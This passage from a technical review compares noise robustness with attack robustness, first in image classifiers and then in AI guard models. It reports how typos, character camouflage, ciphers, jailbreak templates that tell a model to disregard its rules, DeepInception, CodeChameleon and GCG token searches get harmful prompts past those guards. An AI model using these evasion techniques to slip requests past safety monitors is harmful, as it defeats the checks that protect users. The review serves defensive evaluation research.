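Setting b equal to a turns the left side into the probability that K is zero, which is μ. So μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and rearranging gives:

a ≤ √(n ln(1/μ) / 2)

The mean number of edits needed to reach the nearest error thus grows no faster than the square root of the message's length, while the number of characters the noise changes grows in proportion to the length. The table shows the result when noise changes 5% of characters and the classifier gets 1% of noisy versions wrong.

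| | 200 characters | 20,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Characters changed by the noise, on average | 10 | 1,000 |
| Mean edits from a noisy version to the nearest error, at most | 21 | 215 |
| The same, allowing for the fact that noise leaves 95% of characters alone | 11 | 95 |
| Edits that are enough for 99% of noisy versions | 43 | 430 |

For the short message, the limit of 21 edits adds no information, because an attacker could undo the ten typos and insert ten others known to cause an error in about 20 edits. A sharper version of the inequality lowers the limit to 11, which is still at least as many changes as the noise makes. For the long message, the limit is about a fifth of the number of changes the noise makes, or a tenth with the sharper version. At these rates, the simple limit falls below the amount of noise only when a message exceeds about 920 characters, or 150 words. Errors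 under typos are therefore weak evidence of a nearby attack on a short chat message, but much stronger evidence of one on a long document.

Making the classifier more accurate under noise raises this limit very little. If it misclassified one in a million noisy versions of the long message instead of one in a hundred, the limit would rise from 215 edits to 372.

The calculation depends on the typos being independent. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem for inputs made of independent parts could not apply to language as a whole, because each letter depends on its neighbours, but here only the noise has to be independent. Some noise is not independent, such as when a bad scan garbles text in blocks of ten characters. The long message then has 2,000 independent parts instead of 20,000, and the limit becomes 68 blocks, which may mean 680 characters.

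Like the isoperimetric inequality, the limit applies to the distance from a noisy version of a message to the nearest error, and the clean message could be further from any error. This matters less for text than for images, because an attacker can start from a version full of typos. If 1% of such versions get past the classifier, an attacker who makes 69 independent tries has an even chance of success without searching for the nearest error. The distance to that error matters when the attacker has few tries or when the system rejects text that is too garbled.

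An attacker can use a nearby error only if they can find it. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proves that, when the parts of an input are independent, an algorithm can find such errors in polynomial time. The number of changes needed grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of parts. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the changed text will still express the attacker's request.

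The majority vote also has a version for text. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes characters or other units at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, and its guarantees are stated as a number of edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) notes that certified defences have seen limited use in language, partly because text is discrete.

*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a transformer, the type of network behind most guard models, gives nearly the same output for two inputs if they have the same number of tokens (the units of text that the model reads), end in the same token, and differ in a small enough share of the rest. That share may be tiny for a real guard model, and the result doesn't cover misspellings that change the number of tokens. But the share of edits in McDiarmid's limit shrinks towards zero as messages grow, so if typos cause errors in 1% of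 the noisy versions of a sufficiently long message, most of the other versions must have scores close to the threshold or already beyond it.

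## Do the two kinds of robustness rise and fall together in image classifiers?

The flat-boundary formula connects a classifier's errors under Gaussian noise to the distance to its nearest error. It does not cover fog, blur, poor lighting or bad framing, which also affect real images. In 2019, two studies tested whether classifiers that remain accurate under such disturbances also withstand attacks, and reached opposite conclusions.

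### Two studies from 2019

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained networks to tell apart photographs of birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They scored each network on each disturbance:

robustness score = accuracy on disturbed images / accuracy on clean images

Their ordinary network labelled 83% of clean images correctly. It scored 0.81 under Gaussian noise, so its accuracy there was about 67%.

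They then trained a network on ten disturbances, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. Its mean score across the ten was 0.97, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary network. Next they attacked both networks with four methods that use a network's internals to change every pixel by 0.5% to 5% of its range. The network trained on disturbances did hardly any better against these attacks, scoring 0.02, 0.08, 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.02, 0.07, 0.00 and 0.04 for the ordinary network.

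Laugros and his co-authors adversarially trained four more networks, each on one of the attacks. This raised scores under attack to between 0.27 and 0.89, but the mean score on the ten disturbances stayed at 0.84 or 0.85. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

Ford and colleagues used a benchmark derived from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, which has become the usual test of noise robustness in images. It applies 15 disturbances to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. The disturbances are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital distortions (low contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C applies similar disturbances to the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

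On CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary network had an average accuracy of 76.3%. Adversarial training raised this to 80.9%, and training on Gaussian noise raised it to 81.2%. Noise training also made the network harder to attack, though less than adversarial training did. Ford and colleagues concluded that researchers studying noise and researchers studying attacks were working on "essentially the same problem in two different ways".

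Their results also included a large exception. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the noise-trained one 19.4%. Heavy fog had a similar effect.

### What the averages hide

The same exception appears in Laugros and colleagues' data. The table compares their ordinary network with one trained on PGD, an attack that alters the image over several steps.

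| Disturbance | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 | +0.16 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 | +0.14 |
| Periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| Upside-down image | 0.78 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Covered patch | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 | −0.03 |
| Brightness change | 0.94 | 0.87 | −0.07 |
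| Shifted image | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.08 |
| Low contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 | −0.12 |

The gains add up to 0.38 and the losses to 0.34, so the mean barely changes. Adversarial training changed the network's response to most of the disturbances, which would be unlikely if the two kinds of robustness were independent. It improved robustness to noise and blur but reduced robustness to contrast changes, as Ford and colleagues also found.

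The two studies differ mainly in what they averaged. Laugros and colleagues began with three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur. They found that training on one kind of noise helped with the others, and likewise for blur, so they kept one noise and one blur to avoid counting the same ability repeatedly. If they had kept all seven, and each had scored the same as the one kept from its group, the mean would have risen from 0.83 to 0.88. Eight of the 15 disturbances that Ford and colleagues averaged were noise or blur.

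Even with a fixed list of disturbances, whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on how the results are averaged. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that it raised a network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81%, but worsened its mean corruption error from 100 to 108. This second measure, proposed by Hendrycks and Dietterich, divides the error rate for each disturbance by that of a reference network, here the ordinary one, before averaging. Adversarial training raised the error rate under brightness changes from 5% to 13%, more than doubling it, and lowered the error rate under one type of noise from 32% to 17%, roughly halving it. The change under noise is larger in percentage points, but the change under brightness has more effect on the mean corruption error.

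Robustness scores can overstate the benefit of adversarial training because they are divided by clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. Laugros and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained networks. If it fell from 83% to 75%, accuracy under Gaussian noise would rise only from 67% to 71% as the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95, and the losses under low contrast would be worse than they look.

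The studies disagree more seriously about whether training on noise protects against attacks. The network trained on ten disturbances improved from 0.81 to 0.96 under Gaussian noise but gained almost nothing under attack. Laugros and colleagues also tried weaker attacks, which they computed on a different network. Against one of these, the ordinary network scored 0.68, which left room for improvement, but the noise-trained network scored 0.67. A difference in training is therefore a more likely explanation than attacks so strong that they could have hidden a modest gain. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise as their only disturbance, while Laugros and colleagues mixed it with nine others, including flips and shifts. Neither study tested this explanation.

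### Fine detail and broad patterns

Yin and colleagues looked to spatial frequency to explain why training against attacks helps with noise but hurts with fog. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. High frequencies carry fine detail such as edges and texture, and low frequencies carry broad changes of light and dark. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, so it obscures the fine detail first. Blur removes fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mainly alter the broad patterns.

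Yin and colleagues hypothesized that adversarial training and noise training both teach a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to 1,000 test images and measured the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Both specially trained networks did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest ones. When they added only very low-frequency noise, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

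The explanation fits six of the ten disturbances in the table. The PGD-trained network gained on noise, on blur, and on periodic interference when the pattern was fine. It lost on changes in contrast, brightness and colour, which affect an image broadly. The explanation makes no clear prediction for the other four. Shifting a photograph, for example, hardly changes its balance of fine and broad detail, so the loss of 0.08 on shifted images needs another explanation.

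Yin and colleagues also found a case that their frequency-based account doesn't explain. Training a network on random noise with the same strength as fog at every frequency lowered its accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%, although their account predicts an improvement. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy, but cannot ignore broad patterns, because these hold most of the information in a photograph.

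In an experiment more relevant to the link between noise and attacks, they trained a network with a filter in front of it that removed fine detail from every image. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 77.3% to 83.0%, about the same as with noise training (82.9%), but accuracy fell under fog and low contrast. The network showed the same pattern of gains and losses as networks trained on noise or attacks, though it had seen neither in training.

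We shouldn't expect such a filter to stop an attacker. Yin and colleagues point out that an ordinary network makes errors at almost every frequency, so an attacker who cannot use fine detail can search for broader changes that work. Adversarial training also moved the successful attacks towards lower frequencies. Less reliance on fine detail can thus explain why adversarial training helps with noise, but other methods can reduce that reliance and still leave a network easy to attack.

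The losses under fog and low contrast seem avoidable. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images. It improved accuracy on all but one of the disturbances in CIFAR-10-C, even after they removed the transformations that changed brightness or contrast.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, improved both kinds of robustness in the same network. They combined a form of adversarial training with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Adversarial training alone lowered the score under fog from 0.48 to 0.15, while the combination raised it to 0.59. The network trained with both beat the ordinary one on all 19 disturbances and all five attacks, with slightly better clean accuracy.

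Mixup supplied much of the improvement on fog and contrast, but a network trained with Mixup alone still scored 0.00 against PGD. The network trained with both Mixup and a simpler, one-step attack scored only 0.08. Training on one-step attacks is known to protect poorly against attacks that take several steps.

### Noise as a check on claimed defences

Ford and colleagues used the connection to show that a noise test can give early warning of a defence that doesn't work. Researchers had published several defences for image classifiers that later turned out to be ineffective. Some compressed the image or reduced its number of colours before classifying it, and others resized it at random. These steps left the usual attack methods without useful gradients, so the attacks failed to find errors that were still there. When Ford and colleagues tested the defences under Gaussian noise, they found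 no improvement.

The noise test needs only random samples, so it takes little compute and does not depend on a search for the nearest error. Finding the exact distance to that error is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and it has to be solved again for every image. Testers who want that distance therefore usually rely on a search that may fail.

A poor result on this test is a reason to suspect a defence, but it does not prove that the defence has failed. The adversarially trained MNIST network did worse than an ordinary network under noise even though it resisted small changes to every pixel, so the test would have counted against a defence that worked within its limits. A good result is even weaker evidence that a defence works. The network trained on ten disturbances would have passed easily, yet it scored 0.08 or less when the attacker knew its internals.

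Gains under noise can also be narrow. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it at the highest noise level in the ImageNet-C benchmark. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% accurate on the published ImageNet-C images. The published images have the same noise but were compressed as JPEGs, a difference people can barely see.

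Ford and colleagues recommended that papers on defences also report results on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, and some now do. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares several adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C and finds that its own method has the highest accuracy at every strength of disturbance. Because all the networks compared were adversarially trained, the results don't show whether adversarial training itself raised or lowered accuracy on disturbed images.

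### Larger comparisons

Later studies of dozens or hundreds of networks show that the correlation between the two kinds of robustness can be positive, negative or absent, depending on which networks a study includes. Researchers still tend to treat the two as separate topics. For example, *AR2* (2025), which presents a method for repairing networks that fail on disturbed images, describes them as two major types of robustness with different remedies.

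*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet networks. Many came in both ordinary and adversarially trained versions, and the table shows five of these pairs. The ImageNet-C score is 100 for a network that makes no errors and 0 for one that does as badly as AlexNet, a network from 2012. The attack could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255.

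| Design | ImageNet-C score, ordinary | ImageNet-C score, adversarially trained | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 23.3 | 15.3 | 34.1% |
| ResNet152 | 30.7 | 24.4 | 46.7% |
| ViTB | 34.3 | 36.6 | 49.7% |
| SwinB | 45.6 | 39.3 | 57.3% |
| ConvNextL | 55.4 | 40.7 | 60.1% |

Each row on its own suggests a trade-off. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained eleven designs for which they also had an ordinary version. Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet-C score in all of them except ViTB. The researchers suggest that attack inputs served as extra training data for that type of network, which has fewer built-in assumptions about images.

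Among the twelve networks that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained, those with higher accuracy under attack almost always had higher ImageNet-C scores too (the rank correlation is 0.99). Better network designs probably explain this, since accuracy on clean images also rises, from 67% for ResNet50 to 79% for ConvNextL. Either test could therefore be used to pick the best of these twelve networks. But the correlation would mislead someone deciding whether to train a given network adversarially, because the training would probably lower its ImageNet-C score.

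*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, found no statistically significant correlation between robustness to attack and robustness to the ImageNet-C disturbances across 326 ImageNet networks (p = 0.84). In a smaller set of networks, chosen to resemble those in an earlier study, the correlation was 0.65.

The direction of the correlation also depended on the type of network. It was positive among Transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start, and negative among convolutional networks, which process small neighbouring patches and gradually combine them. The negative correlation appeared only among convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection, not among those trained on a much larger one.

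Some of the negative correlation may come from a weak attack test. Hesse and colleagues included 19 convolutional designs trained with three recent recipes that use longer training or more varied training images. The longest of these recipes raised the average score under their attacks from 0.12 to 0.47 and cut the score on ImageNet-C from 0.50 to 0.06. But under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, the same recipe raised the score only from 0.03 to 0.05. Most of the apparent resistance therefore arose because the weaker attacks failed to find errors, as with the defences that Ford and colleagues examined. The poor results on ImageNet-C could have been an early sign of this problem.

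Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, and their statistically significant conclusions did not change. This is weaker support than it seems, because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly every network without adversarial training to below 10%. When most scores are close to zero, small differences between them are weak evidence of which networks are harder to attack.

A weaker attack separates the scores more but may rank the networks differently. Liu and colleagues compared two ResNet152 networks, one adversarially trained on changes of up to 16 steps and the other on changes of up to 4. The network trained on the larger changes had lower accuracy than the other under an attack of 4 steps (41.0% against 46.7%) but higher accuracy under an attack of 8 steps. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares accuracy under attack with scores on many other vision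 tests, and likewise reports that some correlations changed considerably with the strength of the attack.

Larger-scale adversarial training may reduce the conflict. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models that take images as input, using image-processing networks from AdvXL, a project that applied adversarial training to very large networks and datasets. These models captioned and answered questions about disturbed images better than models with other attack-resistant image networks, for every type and strength of disturbance. This result fits the pattern among Liu and colleagues' twelve networks, but it does not show whether an ordinary image network of the same size would have done even better.

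## Do guard models that withstand typos also withstand attacks?

Among image classifiers, the correlation between noise robustness and attack robustness depended on which networks a study included. There is less evidence on guard models. Bassani and Sanchez made the fullest direct comparison, testing 15 models on the same prompts with typos and under four kinds of attack. Models that missed fewer misspelled requests also tended to miss fewer requests under attack, but the correlation was loose and came partly from models that flag almost anything oddly written.

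### The test

Thirteen of the models are guard models: four versions of IBM's Granite Guardian, six of Llama Guard, two of Google's ShieldGemma, and MD-Judge, from an academic group. The other two are both Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, with two different sets of instructions. Each model labelled 100 blatantly harmful prompts and 100 safe ones. The safe prompts serve as a control, because a model could catch every misspelled harmful request by flagging every misspelled prompt.

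Bassani and Sanchez altered the prompts in four ways without adding text meant to fool a model.

- **Typos.** Software picked out each prompt's keywords and put one typo in each. In separate runs, the typo was a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter, two swapped letters, or a mix of these. Extra and wrong letters came from neighbouring keys on a US keyboard.
- **Camouflage.** They disguised the keywords in six ways, such as dropping the vowels or replacing letters with similar-looking characters.
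- **Ciphers.** They used three common codes, including Morse.
- **Veiled wording.** They rewrote the unsafe prompts by hand with euphemisms and indirect phrases, because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

All four families of attack come from earlier work on chatbots. Jailbreak templates are ready-made texts from online forums that surround any request with instructions, such as telling the model to disregard its rules. DeepInception places the request inside a story with several layers, and CodeChameleon encodes it and presents it as a programming task. These three attacks use the same texts against every model. GCG adapts to the model under test by using the guard model's internals to search for one, two or four tokens to add to the end of the prompt.

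The table shows the results for four of the models. "Worst of five" counts a prompt as missed if any of its five typo versions gets past the model.

| | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe prompts missed** | | | | |
| Unaltered | 14% | 1% | 0% | 28% |
| One kind of typo | 16–34% | 6–13% | 0–1% | 34–43% |
| Worst of five kinds of typo | 48% | 20% | 2% | 48% |
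| Worst of six kinds of camouflage | 64% | 32% | 2% | 64% |
| Veiled wording | 48% | 32% | 7% | 49% |
| One searched token | 42% | 54% | 32% | 61% |
| Four searched tokens | 99% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| **Safe prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Unaltered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| One kind of typo | 0% | 0–2% | 7–27% | 0% |

With 100 prompts, these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 20% runs from about 13% to 29%.

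### Random typos and chosen typos

Llama Guard 3 8B missed between 6% and 13% of the unsafe prompts, depending on the kind of typo. An attacker who could try all five kinds would get 20% of them through. If the five kinds of typo caused failures independently, the formula for repeated tries would predict about twice as many:

1 − 0.89 × 0.94 × 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.92 ≈ 39%

If the same prompts failed every time, the rate would be 13%, the same as for the most effective kind of typo alone. The measured rate is much closer to 13% than to the rate for independent failures, so the failures were concentrated in a small group of vulnerable prompts. The first Llama Guard shows the same pattern. It missed 16% to 34% of prompts for each kind of typo, and 48% with at least one of the five kinds, while independent failures would have given about 79%.

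Five tries cover only a few of the many versions of a prompt that each kind of typo can produce, so the 20% is a lower limit on what a patient attacker could achieve with one typo per keyword.

The 84 jailbreak templates got unsafe prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B 10% of the time on average, but each of the 100 prompts got through with at least one template. For eight other models, too, every prompt got through with at least one template. Llama Guard 3 1B missed 5% on average, but 100% when the attacker could pick the template for each prompt. A few templates that work on nearly any request would produce these figures. An attacker's success with templates seems to depend mostly on finding the right one, which then works on other requests too, whereas success with typos depends mostly on the request.

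Choosing the worst of five typos can be as effective as a very limited search. On five of the 15 models, it got more prompts through than the one-token GCG attack did. Mistral under MD-Judge's instructions, for instance, missed 36% of prompts with typos and 15% with the token. Choosing the typos requires only the model's verdicts, while GCG requires access to its internals. With two tokens, however, GCG beat the typos on every model. The average miss rate across all models was 31% for the worst of five typos, 45% for one searched token, 78% for two and 96% for four.

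### How closely the results go together

Across the 15 models in Bassani and Sanchez's results, those with more misses under the worst of five typos also tend to have more misses under the one-token attack. The correlation, calculated from their results, is about 0.62, or 0.54 without the four Granite Guardian models.

These figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.16 to 0.86, and the interval for the second includes zero. Both intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the models were independent. Six of the models are versions of Llama Guard, and MD-Judge is fine-tuned from a Mistral model that appears twice more in the list.

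Errors on unaltered prompts account for some of the correlation, but not all of it. ShieldGemma 9B missed 28% of the unaltered unsafe prompts, and most of those misses will count against it in both tests. Subtracting each model's misses on unaltered prompts from both of its scores lowers the correlation to 0.51, or 0.49 without Granite Guardian.

The correlation also depends on the attack. The table compares misses under the worst of five typos with misses under the worst variant of each attack. Bassani and Sanchez also tested their own reworded version of DeepInception.

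| Attack | All 15 models | Without Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| DeepInception, reworded | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| One searched token | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The lowest correlations may reflect the tests more than the models. Thirteen of the 15 models missed at least 84% of the prompts under CodeChameleon, and with four searched tokens, every model missed between 81% and 100%. When an attack beats almost every model, there is little difference between the models for their typo scores to predict.

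A model's typo results are a poor guide to how it will do under attack, even where the attack separates the models well. Seven models missed between 44% and 56% under the worst of five typos, but under the one-token attack their miss rates ranged from 42% for the first Llama Guard to 97% for Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 3 8B did better on typos than any other model outside the Granite Guardian family, but it missed 54% under the one-token attack, which was more than the average.

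The two versions of Mistral are the same network and differ only in their instructions. Switching to MD-Judge's instructions reduced misses much more under the one-token attack, from 89% to 15%, than under typos, from 50% to 36%. Under the four-token attack, the version with MD-Judge's instructions still missed 86%.

### Why Granite Guardian looks robust

The Granite Guardian models missed at most 5% of unsafe prompts with any of five kinds of typo, and at most 7% with any kind of camouflage. Their results on safe prompts suggest that they did this by flagging altered text whether or not it was unsafe. They flagged only 1% to 3% of unaltered safe prompts, but 7% to 62% of safe prompts with typos, depending on the model and the kind of typo. When similar-looking characters replaced letters, the models flagged 92% to 99% of safe prompts. No other model flagged more than 3% of safe prompts with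 typos.

The sum of a classifier's miss rate and false alarm rate shows how much it still relies on the content of a prompt. A classifier that ignores content flags safe and unsafe prompts equally often, so its two rates add up to 100%. A perfect classifier scores 0%. When letters were replaced with similar-looking characters, Granite Guardian 3 2B missed no unsafe prompts but flagged 99% of the safe ones, for a total of 99%. Granite Guardian 3 8B labelled every prompt in Morse code safe and every prompt written as numeric character codes unsafe.

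The models still respond to content when the text has ordinary typos. Averaged over the five kinds of typo, the two error rates add up to about 10% for Llama Guard 3 8B and for Llama Guard Defensive, a version made by Nvidia, and to between 12% and 47% for the Granite Guardian models. If both errors matter equally, the two Llama Guards are the most robust of the 15 models tested, and Granite Guardian 3 2B is the least robust. Using this total to measure typo robustness lowers its correlation with misses under the one-token attack from 0.62 to about 0.43.

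A general tendency to label things unsafe can therefore make a model look robust to both typos and attacks. Nvidia also made a version called Llama Guard Permissive. The Defensive version missed fewer unsafe prompts than the Permissive one under the worst of five typos (24% against 39%) and under one token chosen by search (15% against 26%). But it also flagged more safe prompts when they contained similar-looking characters (49% against 25%) or sat inside jailbreak templates (52% against 18%). MD-Judge missed no unsafe requests in any of the 84 jailbreak templates, but it flagged 89% of the safe requests.

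Another possible explanation is that some models were trained on particular attacks. According to Bassani and Sanchez, Granite Guardian and MD-Judge are the only tested models whose developers report training them on attacks. Granite Guardian missed at most 2% of unsafe requests inside DeepInception's original stories, but in 18 of 20 combinations of model and story it also flagged at least 92% of the safe requests. It may have learned to recognise the template. To check, Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template while keeping its logic. The share of unsafe requests that Granite Guardian missed under the worst story rose to between 29% and 98%.

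Bassani and Sanchez conclude that Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma may have seen DeepInception or something similar in training. The rewording may also have made the attack stronger, since 14 of the 15 models missed more requests under the worst reworded story than under the worst original one. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 15% to 68%, and Llama Guard Defensive's from 9% to 97%. Three of the four Granite Guardian models still had the lowest miss rates of the 15. They give no results for safe requests inside the reworded template, so it is unclear whether these three models detected the harmful requests or just flagged the story.

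Training on an attack does not guarantee resistance to it either. Granite Guardian's training data included additions found by GCG, but its four versions still missed 93% to 100% of prompts with four tokens found by search.

### Veiled wording

Veiled wording, such as euphemism, has no odd spelling for a model to react to, so it tests something closer to understanding. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of unsafe prompts reworded this way, more than it missed with the worst of five typos. Granite Guardian missed only 3% to 9%, and the other models missed 21% to 51%. Granite Guardian's low miss rate is the best sign that its robustness is partly real. But Bassani and Sanchez did not test veiled versions of the safe prompts, the control that exposed the problem with typos.

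A later experiment shows why the control matters. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B caught 5% of 105 indirectly worded harmful requests that a chatbot had answered. After training on harmful requests in a range of wordings, it caught 99%, but its false alarms on indirectly worded harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 38%. Adding similarly varied harmless prompts to the training cut false alarms to 1.3%, and the guard still caught about 90% of the harmful requests. Without harmless prompts in the test, the guard trained only on harmful requests would have looked better.

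Ordinary rewording has much less effect than euphemism. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guard models that monitor AI agents on English paraphrases. Paraphrasing changed at most 1.4% of any guard's verdicts, after subtracting the changes in a placebo condition.

Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating good results on their test as evidence of general robustness. Their 100 unsafe prompts are so blatant that models would probably do worse on subtler ones. The test used only English prompts, nearly all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and it included no commercial moderation services. The chatbot may also refuse a prompt that gets past the guard. These limits weaken the evidence from a model's successes more than the evidence from its failures, because a model that misses a blatant request with a typo in it has a problem however few prompts the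 test contains.

### Newer guard models

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It compares the developers' own Russian and English guard model with other openly released guards, most of them newer than those in the earlier study. The developers altered 345 harmful Russian requests in up to eight ways each, such as random capitals, inserted symbols, informal rewriting, and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. They made the same changes to harmless requests. A separate test used 4,417 prompt injections, which are messages that try to override a chatbot's instructions.

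| Model | Harmful requests missed, clean | Harmful requests missed, altered | False alarms, clean | False alarms, altered | Russian prompt injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% | 8% |

Llama Guard 4 shows the same pattern as Granite Guardian. It missed fewer harmful requests when they were garbled, and its false alarms more than tripled. Better understanding is unlikely to explain the drop in misses. The clean and altered tests used different sets of harmless requests, so some of the rise in false alarms may have another cause. Llama Guard 4 would rank among the best of the 15 models that Oblakov and colleagues compare in detail if they were judged only by their misses on altered requests, but it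 was the worst of them at detecting prompt injections in both Russian and English.

YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B had the opposite pattern, missing nearly a third of the altered requests but only 8% of the Russian injections. On another benchmark of attack prompts it missed 5%, and only the larger YuFeng-XGuard model matched that rate.

Across the 15 models, the correlation between misses on altered requests and misses on Russian prompt injections is about 0.30. It rises to 0.55 if false alarms on altered requests count as much as misses. Both figures are positive, as in the earlier study, and uncertain for the same reasons. Oblakov and colleagues also chose most of the 15 for their high overall scores, which tends to weaken such correlations because it excludes models that did badly on both tests. Their attack prompts were all fixed in advance, so the results do not show how the newer models would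 perform against an attacker who searches for prompts that get past them.

The shared baseline errors in these comparisons disappear if every model starts from a perfect score. *Poly-Guard* (2025) ensured this by attacking five guards only with examples that all five had correctly flagged as unsafe. Attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time against a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, and more than 60% of the time on average against Aegis Defensive, Nvidia's name for Llama Guard Defensive. The second result is a reason for caution about that model's good result against a single searched token.

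Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found an effect similar to that of the reworded template. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones, most of which framed harmful requests as research or business. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones, and Granite Guardian 3.3 8B's fell from 85% to 47%.

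The size of this gap depends partly on the mix of prompts. The public set contains hundreds of harmless conversations, while only 10 of the 145 new prompts are harmless, so a model that labels nearly everything safe will score worse on the new set for that reason alone. This explains most of the drop that Young reports for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught only 22% of harmful prompts overall, so its detection rate could not fall much further. It does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because that model caught 82% of harmful prompts overall but at most 36% of the new ones.

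The way prompts were labeled may explain some of the rest of the gap. One new prompt that Young presents as an attack is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would ask innocently. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed as attacks. Young cautions that the gap does not prove that the models had seen the public prompts in training.

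Young suggests that a model whose accuracy stays stable under different instructions may also cope better with new attacks, but Young's own results give little support to this. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point across seven sets of instructions, yet it dropped more on new prompts than any other model's.

Robustness to harmless changes is also less uniform than typo tests alone would show. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to users' queries, as many chatbots do before answering, and this changed 3% to 24% of the guards' verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and 90% of its changed verdicts went from right to wrong. Llama Guard 3 was the most stable of the Llama Guard family when judging queries, but the least stable when judging answers.

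Detection rates similarly vary by type of attack. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares attempts to hijack a chatbot with attempts to extract information from it. One model, d1-3B, detected 72% of hijacking attempts and 41% of extraction attempts, while two others did better on extraction.

The position of a typo can matter as much as the number of typos. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. A probe that reads only the activations at the end of the message caught 97.4% of malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. About three small edits per message, most of them near the end, lowered this to 85.4%. The effect of a typo on the activations fades within about ten tokens, so the same typo early in a long message would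 have barely affected the probe.

David and colleagues also put a typo in every second word. The simple probe lost 6.9 percentage points, less than it had lost from the three edits near the end. Another probe, which averages over the whole message, lost 0.3 points from the edits near the end but 16.8 from the typos in every second word. So the position of the typos determines which probe withstands them better, and an attacker can choose that position without any access to the model.

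## Is a paraphrase noise or an attack?

A paraphrase can be noise or an attack, for the same reason a typo can. But paraphrases are harder to test than typos, because nobody can list them all and each one may change the meaning slightly.

### No natural distance between two wordings

Edit distance, which measures how much of the text differs, hardly predicts whether a paraphrase will change a guard model's verdict, though it can set a limit on typos. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* sorted English paraphrases into three groups by edit distance. For all but two guards, the share of changed verdicts was about the same in all three groups. For the other two, it rose only from 0.6% to 1.6% and from 0.7% to 1.8%.

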